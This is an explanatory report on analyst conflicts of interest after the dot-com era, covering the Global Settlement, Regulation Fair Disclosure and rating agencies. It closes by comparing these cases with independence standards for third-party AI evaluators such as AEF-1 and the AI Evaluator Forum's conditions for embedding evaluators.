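Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish ratings on companies' shares, such as "buy" or "sell". Investment bankers at the same firm earn fees from those companies for selling new shares to investors and advising on mergers. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to avoid its shares, so the firm can lose a client by publishing a harsh rating.

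One of the best-known cases involved Henry Blodget, the senior internet analyst at Merrill Lynch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him in 2003, and its *Complaint* quotes his team's e-mails at length. Blodget settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Merrill rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), with one number for the next twelve months and another for the longer term. In September 2000 it won the job of raising money for the European subsidiary of GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, and then prepared to start rating GoTo's own shares. A junior analyst told Blodget that there was "no reason to own now" and that the rating would be a 3-2 if banking were not a factor. The analyst wrote that "john and mary smith are losing their retirement" because the team didn't want to anger GoTo's finance chief.

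In reply to a later message, a banker wrote that nobody had an interest in seeing a 3-2 rating, and that the plan was to publish a 3-1 once the share price reached $10. The price passed $10 the following week, and Blodget published a 3-1 on 11 January 2001. That same day, he answered "nothin" when an institutional client asked what was so interesting about GoTo except banking fees.

In April Blodget raised GoTo's rating to 2-1, when its shares cost $11.57. By 6 May they had almost doubled, and he told a client privately that they were "overdone", but two reports later that month still recommended them. On 25 May GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning towards another bank for its next share issue. The same day a colleague sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and his delighted reply included an obscenity about GoTo. A downgrade may well be justified after such a rise in price. Almost any single rating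 can be defended in a similar way, so outsiders could hardly have proved the conflict without the e-mails.

Banking revenue also affected the analysts' pay. In November 2000 Merrill asked them to report what they had done for the bankers that year. Blodget listed more than 52 completed or potential deals and estimated that deals his group had worked on brought in about $115 million. From 1999 to 2001 he rated no internet share 4 or 5. The group vetoed deals when it couldn't support a favourable rating, but investors never saw its arguments with the bankers.

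Salomon Smith Barney faced similar allegations. In its complaint against Jack Grubman, the firm's telecommunications analyst, the SEC said that bankers pressed him not to downgrade certain companies and that he went on advising investors to buy their shares. According to the SEC's fact sheet on the settlements, Grubman later paid $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and both accepted permanent bans from the securities industry. Grubman also neither admitted nor denied the charges.

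### What the firms agreed to

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, brought the first case in April 2002, and federal and state regulators then investigated the industry together. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) gives each firm's share of the bill, in millions of dollars:

| Firm | Penalties and repaid profits | Independent research | Investor education | Total |
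|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon Smith Barney (Citigroup) | 300 | 75 | 25 | 400 |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | 150 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Merrill Lynch | 100 | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Morgan Stanley | 50 | 75 | 0 | 125 |
| Goldman Sachs | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Bear Stearns | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| J.P. Morgan | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Lehman Brothers | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| UBS Warburg | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Piper Jaffray | 25 | 7.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
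| **All ten** | **875** | **432.5** | **80** | **1,387.5** |

Merrill had already paid its $100 million penalty to the states. Half of the other firms' penalties and repayments went into funds for their customers, and half went to the states. Before Judge William Pauley approved the settlement in October 2003, he pointed out that an affiliate of one defendant managed the court accounts due to receive the money. The parties moved the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners accepted much the same terms in 2004.

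Under the SEC's *Addendum A*, Deutsche Bank's version of those terms, analysts and bankers had to have separate managers, offices and budgets, and bankers lost their say over which companies the analysts covered. Analysts could no longer help to pitch for banking business or join "roadshows", the tours on which a company and its bankers promote a share issue. A firm that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why, so it couldn't quietly drop a client to avoid giving it a bad rating.

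The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay and barred firms from basing that pay on banking revenue. A "significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on the quality and accuracy of the research. Firms could judge this by comparing ratings with how the shares later performed, or by asking investors what they thought of the work. They had to set the criteria in writing beforehand and record the basis for each decision. But pay could still reflect the whole firm's results, so an analyst who could not earn a bonus for helping to win GoTo's business still had a small stake in the bankers winning it.

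The settlement still allowed analysts and bankers to talk, because a sceptical analyst can prevent a firm from selling bad shares to the public. The SEC's *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003) describes the aim as keeping the analyst a "gatekeeper" for share issues rather than a "marketer or cheerleader". A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a deal had to ask through the head of research, or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. People in the industry call this chaperoning. If a committee of the firm asked for analysts' views while reviewing a deal, the firm also had to let them speak without the deal's bankers in the room.

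Firms had to warn on the first page of each research report that they did business with the companies they covered and might have a conflict of interest. Every quarter they also had to publish their analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, with the analysts' names. The disclosure terms did not require a total count of buy, hold and sell ratings, although a patient reader could compile a rough count from the quarterly lists. The warning was the same on every report, so the lists were probably more useful, because readers could check old price targets to see which analysts had been wrong.

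Each firm also had to hire an independent monitor to check its compliance. The firm paid the monitor, but regulators had to approve the choice, and the firm couldn't dismiss the monitor without the SEC's written consent. The monitor also couldn't take other work from the firm for three years afterwards. These terms protected the monitor more than an AI developer protects an embedded evaluator, whose access the developer can end.

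### The research that firms had to buy for their clients

The most unusual term required each firm to give its clients a second opinion by contracting with at least three independent research providers for five years and offering their reports free of charge. An independent consultant acceptable to regulators, rather than the firm, had the final say over which reports to provide (SEC, 2003).

A salesperson who suggested buying a share had to mention any independent research on it. Trade confirmations and regular account statements showed the independent ratings alongside the firm's own. Institutions with at least $10 million in securities received these notices only if they asked. This was a sensible way to spend the money, because the clients who most needed a second opinion would see one when they were about to buy.

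The official record of compliance doesn't show whether the independent research helped clients. Regulators checked that firms told clients about the research, and between 2005 and 2010 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, twice took action against firms that hadn't. Firms also reported lapses themselves, mostly missing notices on statements and confirmations. None of these checks measured how many clients opened a report or changed their minds after reading one. The firms had committed $432.5 million to the research, nearly a third of the whole settlement, and the obligation to provide it ended for most of them in July 2009.

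### Did ratings become less biased?

In *Securities Research* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed ten academic studies of the reforms. Six examined whether ratings had become less optimistic, and five of those found that they had. The sixth, a working paper by Leslie Boni, found more optimism at the settlement firms but did not adjust for differences between analysts.

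Brad Barber and three colleagues studied analysts' ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. At one point analysts at banks and brokers issued 35 buy ratings for every sell, but by the end of the period the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1.

The settlement can explain little of that change. Buy ratings began to decline in mid-2000, as the internet bubble was collapsing, almost three years before the firms signed. The data ended before the judge approved the settlement. Firms may have become more careful once Spitzer's investigation was public, but analysts would have disliked more shares in those years under any rules.

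A better test is to compare analysts who have a conflict of interest with analysts who don't, since a falling market affects both. Suppose that before the reforms, analysts with a conflict rate 70% of companies a buy and other analysts rate 60% a buy, and that afterward both groups rate 45% a buy. The market could explain the 15-point fall among analysts without a conflict. The fall among analysts with a conflict is 25 points, and the extra 10 points are more likely to reflect the reforms.

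Ohad Kadan and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2009, using real ratings from November 2000 to December 2004. Before the reforms, analysts whose firms had recently sold a company's shares were more likely than others to rate that company a buy. This bias largely disappeared after August 2002. These analysts were still less likely than others to issue a hold or a sell, which suggests they remained reluctant to offend a client.

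The second period in Kadan and colleagues' study starts more than seven months before the settlement, so the study measures the combined effect of several reforms. In May 2002 the SEC had approved industry rules that stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports. In February 2003 the SEC adopted a rule requiring analysts to certify that their reports reflected their own views. In July 2003, after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the industry rules also banned retaliation against analysts who criticised a banking client. An exhibit filed with the SEC attributes "sweeping changes" in how firms produce research to the combination of the industry rules, the certification rule and the settlement.

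The industry rules generally applied to all brokers, while the settlement bound only twelve firms, so the settlement's own effect should appear as a difference between those firms and their competitors. A 2004 working paper by Leonardo Madureira compared the ten original firms with the next ten largest brokers from July 1995 to December 2003. Analysts in both groups became less optimistic, but those at the settlement firms started to issue negative ratings much more often than the others. The data end only two months after the court approved the settlement, which is very early to judge a reform of this size.

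Yuyan Guan, Hai Lu and Franco Wong studied a longer period, from 1998 to 2007, and treated 2002 and 2003 as a transition. They too found that analysts at the settlement banks became less optimistic relative to others. Share prices mostly rose between 2004 and 2007, so a falling market can't explain that result. But the settlement firms were also the ones regulators had publicly accused, and embarrassment or fear of lawsuits might have made their analysts more cautious even without separation from the bankers. The reforms as a whole probably reduced bias, and the settlement probably reduced it further at the firms that signed it, but these studies can't show by how much.

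Using data from 1994 to 2005, Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen found that analysts were more optimistic when the company they covered was raising money and when their own employer did underwriting business. The link weakened after the 2002 industry rules but did not vanish. Ran Barniv and three colleagues compared analysts' ratings with the share values implied by their earnings forecasts. Before 2000, analysts tended to give better ratings to shares that looked worse on their own forecasts. This pattern faded after Regulation Fair Disclosure, which limited what companies could tell analysts privately, and reversed after the research reforms.

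### Was the advice more useful?

Reducing analysts' bias towards clients does not necessarily make them better at picking shares. Three of the four studies that examined investors' reactions found that changes in analysts' ratings were either as informative as before or less so. The fourth, by Michael Cliff, found that share prices reacted more strongly to buy and sell ratings after the 2002 rules. Three studies tested whether following the ratings had become more profitable, and only one found signs that it had.

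Guan and colleagues found that investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate after the settlement compared with those of other analysts. Armen Hovakimian and Ekkachai Saenyasiri found that analysts in general overestimated earnings less. Both findings can be true, because forecasts can become less biased and less accurate at the same time. For example, an analyst whose two forecasts are too high by 4 and 6 cents has a bias of 5 cents and an average miss of 5 cents. If the next two are 8 cents too high and 8 cents too low, the bias is zero but the average miss is 8 cents.

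Separating analysts from investment bankers may have deprived them of useful information as well as relieving pressure, since bankers often know a company well. Analysts were also hearing less from company managers because of Regulation Fair Disclosure, so any loss of information can't be attributed to the settlement alone. Officials at one institutional money manager told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better, which is a fair summary of the studies.

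There is also some doubt about how much harm the biased ratings did. The economist Erik Sirri argued that the SEC's cases never clearly linked the conflicts to investors' losses, and some studies suggest that market prices already allowed for analysts' optimism. But such prices don't protect all investors equally. Gus De Franco, Hai Lu and Florin Vasvari studied trading in the period when the settlement firms' analysts allegedly issued biased ratings, and found evidence that money had moved from individual investors to institutions. Blodget's e-mails fit this finding, because the client who got an honest answer about GoTo was an institution.

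Regulators thought the reforms were working, partly because they found few serious violations. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA carried out 36 examinations that covered compliance with the settlement and found problems in eight, mostly minor disclosure failures. One firm admitted that its system had failed for almost nine months to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers.

Under the industry rules, FINRA found deficiencies in 309 of 791 examinations, though these too were mostly technical. The yearly number with deficiencies fell from 79 in 2005 to 23 in 2010 because FINRA did far fewer examinations; the proportion barely changed, from about 36% to 35%. FINRA took ten enforcement actions in those six years over conflicts between research and banking. Three were against firms outside the settlement that had let bankers influence analysts' pay, so some firms clearly still had an incentive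 to do this.

### Does the settlement still bind anyone?

The settlement's restrictions on research no longer bind any firm. Its terms always allowed general rules to replace them. In 2010 a court removed several restrictions that industry rules mostly duplicated. In 2012 GAO noted that some of the remaining protections had no equivalent in the rules for other firms, whose clients might therefore be less well protected, and recommended that the SEC consider extending them to all firms. FINRA adopted a broader rule, Rule 2241, in 2015. The settling firms then asked to be released from the remaining restrictions, and the SEC consented on 5 December 2025, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

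Eleven days later the court ended all the remaining terms on separation and disclosure, as NYU Law's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2025) records for Merrill. The motion did not concern the original injunctions against breaking certain securities laws and industry rules again, so those may still stand, though they add little to what the law requires of every firm.

Rule 2241 keeps most of the settlement's substance. In defending the decision, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, lists the rule's main requirements (Cook, in *Time to Move On*): bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The rule covers more than 250 firms in addition to the settlement's surviving firms, and requires them to manage every material conflict, not only those with banking. The main relaxation is that firms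 may now decide when conversations between analysts and bankers need a chaperone.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to this change in a *Wall Street Journal* article headed "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". Two SEC directors replied that keeping the settlement would favour "nostalgia over progress", according to *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Cook, who was defending his own organisation's rule, pointed to a 2014 case in which analysts at several settlement firms and at one firm outside the settlement had improperly solicited business from the same company. The settlement had not prevented this misconduct, and FINRA was able to punish it under its own rules.

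Cook is right that a rule for the whole industry is better than one for twelve firms, some of which no longer exist. But Levitt has a point about chaperones. When Merrill's analysts were discussing GoTo's rating with bankers, the firm already had a written policy against showing bankers unpublished ratings, and a compliance officer in the room would have told Blodget about it. In July 2001, six months after publishing the rating, he wrote that he had only just learned about the policy and that some of those conversations might have been "a technical violation" of it.

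## What did Regulation Fair Disclosure change, and what did it cost?

The Global Settlement dealt with bankers who pressured analysts at their own firms. The companies that analysts covered could also pressure them by deciding who heard important news first. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC adopted in August 2000, restricts this practice. Analysts with personal ties to managers seem to have lost a large advantage once it took effect. But some small companies lost all analyst coverage, and private meetings between analysts and managers continued.

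### Favoured analysts before 2000

A company that expected disappointing results might once have warned a few analysts or big investors before telling the public. Those investors could then sell their shares at the old price to people who didn't know. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the rule, cites press reports about Compaq, Abercrombie & Fitch, Pepsi Bottling and others, though it notes that some of them may not have involved important secrets.

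It was unclear whether this was illegal. In 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Dirks v. SEC* that an insider's tip broke the insider-trading laws only if the insider personally benefited from giving it. A finance chief who privately warned an analyst usually had no obvious personal gain, so many people thought the law allowed it.

The SEC also feared that managers would use important news to win the goodwill of chosen analysts, and it cited reports that companies kept critical analysts out of calls and meetings that others attended. An analyst who missed the call heard the news later than competitors and had less to tell clients. Some investors told the SEC that fear of losing access gave analysts a reason not to say anything negative.

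Companies could still exclude critics under the rule, but exclusion became a weaker punishment. An excluded analyst misses less if managers can't tell the invited analysts anything important. In the earlier inequality for publishing a damaging finding, *b* > *qV*, the rule reduced *V*, the value of access, without directly changing *q*, the added risk of losing it.

Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors, and almost all of them supported it. Securities firms and lawyers warned of a "chilling effect", in which managers who couldn't tell which facts were important enough to fall under the rule would stop talking to outsiders altogether. In response, the SEC narrowed the rule in several ways. It ruled out private lawsuits based solely on a breach and promised not to punish honest mistakes about what was important.

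### What the rule requires

The rule binds companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, but not foreign governments or most foreign companies. It covers statements by directors, executives and press or investor-relations staff, and by anyone else who regularly talks to shareholders or market professionals. If an analyst asks a shop manager how business is going, the rule ordinarily doesn't cover the answer unless senior management told the manager to give it.

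A company may not give material nonpublic information to the following people unless it also tells the public:

- brokers and dealers, including their sell-side analysts;
- investment advisers and large institutional investment managers;
- investment funds, including hedge funds;
- the company's own shareholders, if it can reasonably foresee that they will trade on the information.

Information is "material" if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Many companies wanted a fixed list, but the SEC refused because any list would include trivial items and omit serious ones. It did name some subjects that deserve careful thought, such as earnings, mergers, new products and a change of auditor, though these are not always material. For example, a new flavour of crisps matters less to a food company than a new drug does to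 a small laboratory.

The deadline for telling the public depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must tell the public at the same moment. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has 24 hours, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens for trading if that is later. This period starts once a senior official finds out what was said and either realises that it was material and nonpublic or is reckless in failing to realise it. If an official learns this on a Friday evening, the company has until trading begins on Monday.

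Companies can publish the information in an SEC filing or by any other method that reaches the public broadly. For planned news such as quarterly results, the SEC suggested a press release followed by a conference call that anyone can listen to. The company can still let only analysts ask questions.

A company official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be higher than, lower than, or the same as forecast has probably broken the rule. A hint also counts if its meaning is clear, as does disclosing a material fact in pieces that each seem harmless. Under later SEC staff guidance, a company may sometimes privately confirm a forecast it has already published, but the confirmation can itself convey material information, depending partly on how much time has passed since the forecast.

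Analysts can still benefit from their own research under the rule. A company may give an analyst a minor detail that completes what the SEC calls a "mosaic", even if the mosaic as a whole is important. For example, an analyst who has counted the cars outside a retailer's shops might ask how long customers usually stay, then use the answer and the counts to estimate the quarter's sales. The company doesn't break the rule by answering if the answer alone would mean little to an ordinary investor.

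### Whom companies can still tell in private

A company may share material nonpublic information with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential, and with lawyers, bankers and accountants who already owe the company a duty of trust. The agreement can be spoken, and an executive who carelessly discloses something can still get the agreement afterward, as long as the recipient hasn't yet traded on the information or passed it on.

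This exception is much more useful to a bank advising on a merger than to an analyst, who can't put the confidential information in a published report. When the SEC proposed the rule, it suggested that companies could ask analysts to accept temporary embargoes, as journalists do. Several commenters thought this impractical.

The rule does not cover disclosures to the press. The first draft covered disclosures to "any person" outside the company, but news organisations objected, including Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*. The final version covers only disclosures to people likely to trade on the information or advise others on trading. A company can therefore still give an exclusive to a friendly reporter, although a reporter who traded on it would probably be liable for insider trading.

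Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, also had an exemption at first. Companies could give them nonpublic information solely to prepare a rating, provided the agency made its ratings public. The SEC reasoned that rating agencies, like the media, exist to publish, and it knew of no incidents of selective disclosure involving them. It removed the exemption in October 2010, and the exemption no longer appears in the current text of *General rule regarding selective disclosure* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The change probably mattered less than it seems, because a rating agency can still receive the same information if it agrees to keep it confidential.

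### Did favoured analysts lose their advantage?

*Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) compared share recommendations by analysts who had an educational link to the company's senior officers with those by analysts who had none. Before the rule, the linked analysts' recommendations earned 9.36% a year more. Afterwards the difference was nearly zero.

If these analysts' advantage had come only from greater talent, it should have survived the rule. A worldwide event such as the collapse of the internet bubble is unlikely to explain its disappearance, because the advantage persisted in the United Kingdom, which made no similar change to its law. The comparison can't exclude purely American causes, including the research reforms that began in 2002. Still, such a complete disappearance is hard to explain unless managers had been passing on valuable information.

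Analysts' reports in general also contained less news. In *The effectiveness of Regulation FD*, Gintschel and Markov (2004) compared how far share prices moved, in either direction, when analysts issued forecasts and recommendations in the year before and the year after the rule took effect. The movement was 28% smaller in the second year. The drop varied with characteristics of the brokers and shares that were related to earlier selective disclosure, as one would expect if the rule caused it.

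A smaller price movement is not necessarily a loss to the public. If a company announces its bad news to everyone on Monday, an analyst has less left to reveal on Tuesday. The rule may also have pushed analysts to look for independent information. Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation 'Fair Disclosure'* (2007) describes research by Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder that found this effect.

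*Effect of Reg FD on Information in Analysts' Rating Changes* found no change in how investors responded to analysts' recommendations. It used a random sample of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its result may differ from Gintschel and Markov's because it covered only large companies and only recommendations, whereas they also included earnings forecasts.

The rule's effect also seems to have depended on whether managers feared the SEC, which lost its first court case under the rule in September 2005. The software company Siebel Systems had been publicly gloomy about its business, but its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, sounded more cheerful at a private meeting with an investment firm and at an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. Investors who had been there promptly bought shares, and the price rose by 8%. A Morgan Stanley salesperson told a client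 that the firm's analyst thought "the body language was positive" at the dinner. The judge found no material difference between Goldman's private remarks and the company's public statements, and held that a jump in the share price was not enough to prove one.

The SEC brought no more cases under the rule for about four years. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) used this defeat to test whether enforcement mattered. If managers leaked more once they feared the SEC less, analysts' reports should have contained more news. In a sample of 3,065 shares, the extra daily price movement around analysts' reports grew by 0.09 percentage points in the year after the ruling. This increase was meaningful but not dramatic, at about an eighth of the extra movement around companies' own announcements.

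The increase was greater when an analyst's report mentioned a recent meeting with managers. It was not statistically significant for foreign companies whose shares traded in America, which the rule doesn't cover, though the difference between foreign and American companies was only just significant. While the SEC was inactive, selective disclosure seems to have returned to roughly its level before the rule. The effect faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. This evidence is indirect, because nobody could observe the conversations, but it suggests that the rule had little effect unless the SEC enforced it.

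Private contact continued under the regulation. Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts*. More than half contacted executives of the companies they covered at least five times a year, according to the Fox School of Business' *Despite regulations, financial analysts say private calls executives are essential*. Analysts rated this contact more useful than their own primary research or the company's recent official reports. The average investor-relations officer takes part in more than 230 private meetings a year, according to a study that Ali and colleagues cite.

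One analyst's firm had hired an FBI profiler to teach its staff to tell when managers were lying or uncomfortable. Another analyst said, "We're almost back to where we were pre-Reg FD", but added that the backroom chatter had stopped.

Most of these conversations are presumably legal, since the rule permits minor details and the court in the Siebel case tolerated considerable optimism. Researchers disagree about how valuable they still are. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) cite a review which concluded that the rule had largely eliminated the benefits of access to managers, but they point out that studies using indirect measures leave room for subtler advantages. Analysts would hardly spend so much time on these calls, or pay for a profiler, if they learned nothing from them.

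### What small companies lost

The rule was based on the assumption that companies would replace private briefings with public announcements. A study by Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira, using data on American companies from 1997 to 2002, found that large companies did this but small ones mostly didn't. NBER's *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms* (2005) summarises the results.

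| After the rule | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of analysts following the company | Fell 17% | Rose 7% |
| Voluntary earnings announcements | No significant increase | Almost twice as likely |
| Errors in earnings forecasts | Larger | No significant increase |
| Share-price swings when results came out | Larger | No significant increase |

The small firms had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*. An analyst who covers such a company can't expect many clients to trade its shares, and a private call to the finance chief may have been the only easy way to learn about it. Once those calls became less useful, some analysts evidently decided such companies were no longer worth their time.

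Investors demand a higher return when they know less about a company, so the loss of coverage made it more expensive for small companies to raise money. The magazine CFO reports the added cost as roughly 138 basis points (1.38 percentage points) a year. A small company that raised $10 million would have to earn its investors an extra $138,000 a year.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the internet bubble collapsed midway through the period studied. Brokers were cutting costs, and small companies would probably have lost coverage under any rules. Comparing them with large companies corrects for this only if the crash affected both groups equally, which is doubtful. But the study also found more harm at companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, whose value is harder to explain in a public announcement. That result is harder to attribute to the crash, and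 it fits the view that some information is better explained in conversation.

### AT&T and the falling forecasts

In March 2016 AT&T learned that its smartphone sales had fallen more steeply than expected. Its quarterly revenue was going to miss analysts' estimates by more than $1 billion, according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq (2022), and the company had missed such estimates before. The SEC alleged that three investor-relations executives privately called analysts at about 20 firms, rather than the company announcing the shortfall to everyone.

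The SEC alleged that AT&T aimed to "manage" the analysts into lowering their revenue forecasts so that its results would meet them (The National, *AT&T to pay $6m in penalty to SEC over leak of information*, 2022). According to the complaint, the analysts lowered their forecasts, and the average fell to just below the revenue AT&T later reported.

The new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones because AT&T knew how many phones it had sold. But to anyone watching the forecasts fall, analysts at many firms would have seemed to reach the same conclusion independently, when they had all heard from AT&T. Under the formula for shared errors, 20 forecasters who make exactly the same error are only as informative as one. AT&T also met a target that it had secretly helped to lower, which investors who hadn't received a call might have taken as a sign that the quarter had gone to plan.

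Analysts had little reason to object, since accurate forecasts made them look competent. About a quarter of the analysts in the 2015 survey also felt pressure from their own supervisors to lower their earnings forecasts, presumably because investors are pleased when a company does better than expected.

The SEC sued AT&T and the three executives in federal court in New York in March 2021, five years after the calls. In September 2022 the judge rejected AT&T's challenges to the rule but declined to decide the case for either side without a trial. One reason was that a reasonable jury might find the executives had not acted with the required knowledge or recklessness, according to Mondaq's *SEC Settles Regulation FD Matter with AT&T and Investment Relations Executives*.

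The SEC (2022) announced in December 2022 that AT&T had agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty ever under the rule, and that each executive had agreed to pay $25,000. The settlement ended the case before it reached a jury. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T to Pay $6 Million to SEC Over Private Calls to Analysts* (2022) reported that neither the company nor the executives admitted or denied the allegations. AT&T's penalty was less than 1% of the revenue shortfall that the calls allegedly helped to hide. The company could easily afford it, but the personal fines and publicity may have mattered more to the executives.

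### Rating agencies that knew more

Private information can also help an outsider detect that a company is lying. Huang and Wang describe how they and Pepa Kraft studied 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Egan-Jones had both rated every company involved. Companies pay S&P to rate them and give it confidential information. Egan-Jones is paid by investors and relies mainly on public information.

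S&P's first negative rating actions came 83 to 121 days earlier on average than those of Egan-Jones, even though Egan-Jones doesn't have to please the companies. S&P started downgrading some fraudulent companies up to a year before the fraud came to light, whereas Egan-Jones started about two quarters before.

S&P's analysts see budgets, forecasts and loan agreements, visit the company and meet its senior executives. A company committing fraud is unlikely to give them direct evidence of it, but they may notice that a budget doesn't match the published accounts, or that an executive looks uncomfortable when asked why. The profiler at the analyst's firm was presumably there to teach people to notice similar signs.

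The improvement in detecting fraud was small, however. The researchers' initial statistical model, which used accounting data, share prices, analysts' recommendations and similar evidence, classified companies correctly only 54% of the time. Adding S&P's negative ratings increased correct classifications by 2.5%, compared with about 1% for Egan-Jones's. Even if those figures are percentage points, the better model was right less than 57% of the time, so investors should not treat the absence of a downgrade as proof of honest accounts.

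S&P is also much larger than the other agency, so it may have had more staff or experience to devote to each company. The study shows that a paid agency with private information can outperform an unpaid one without it, but it can't show how well S&P would have done with the same information and no payment from the companies.

Huang and Wang also mention Parmalat, the Italian food company that collapsed in December 2003 after hiding billions of euros of debt. S&P and Moody's, another agency paid by the companies it rates, had begun to downgrade it by November 2002. In the spring of 2003, most share analysts still recommended buying or holding its shares. The case illustrates well what access can reveal, but it is a poor argument against Regulation Fair Disclosure, which didn't apply to foreign companies like Parmalat.

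Rating agencies paid by the companies they rate have done much worse elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big ones gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for the government to punish rating agencies and for investors to sue them over misleading ratings. S&P then became better at detecting accounting fraud, while Egan-Jones did not. Embarrassment over the crisis may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that an agency makes better use of private information when it has something to lose by ignoring it.

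Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to give certain private information to all rating agencies, including those that investors pay, under controlled conditions. An agency like Egan-Jones could then see some of the same evidence as S&P without depending on the company for its fee or its access.

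## What do current independence standards require, and what do they miss?

Regulators now write the independence rules for accountants and rating agencies, but AI evaluators have mostly had to write their own. Their main standard is AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is an association of evaluators whose founders include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, has endorsed key parts of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

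Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so evaluators helped set the standard for their own independence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the organisation's policy work. Young professions normally write their own rules. American accountants set their own auditing standards until Congress gave the job to a public board after Enron collapsed. But it is more important to check what AEF-1 leaves out because evaluators helped write it.

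### AEF-1 clause by clause

Under AEF-1, a developer may not control its evaluator, but an evaluator may have a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes the clauses on control and conflicts in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), and Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions on access and autonomy.

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | A hard case |
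|---|---|---|
| Ownership, funding and payment | The developer has no "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator | An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer |
| Shares | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including any that a competing developer holds in it | An evaluator of OpenAI in which Anthropic has invested |
| Employment | The checklist has a question on whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | A researcher who left the developer last month |
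| Other conflicts | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | A researcher whose sister owns shares in the developer |
| Access | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally a view of the model's internals, with enough time and computing power | Three working days with a new model |
| Editorial control | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | A developer with the right to approve the text |

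The clause on control does not forbid payment. OpenAI could pay for every test an evaluator runs, and the evaluator would still comply unless the money gave OpenAI control. OpenAI would probably have control if it supplied half the evaluator's income, and probably not if it supplied 5%, but the clause sets no threshold.

An evaluator cannot easily exercise its right to decide how to present its results if the developer has to approve the text. No company could veto METR's four-company report of May 2026, to which METR applied AEF-1, but a month later METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can work under both arrangements because AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, not to everything an organisation publishes. Readers therefore have to look for the AEF-1 checklist in each report.

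Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 also presupposes that the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national safety institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. In twelve African evaluation projects, people who designed a test without controlling the computing power, money and model access it required never achieved more than partial independence. METR is far richer than any of these projects, but it too designs tests that it can't run on an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

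### The Forum's letter

After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, the Forum tried to define what that promise should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

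- Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
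- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

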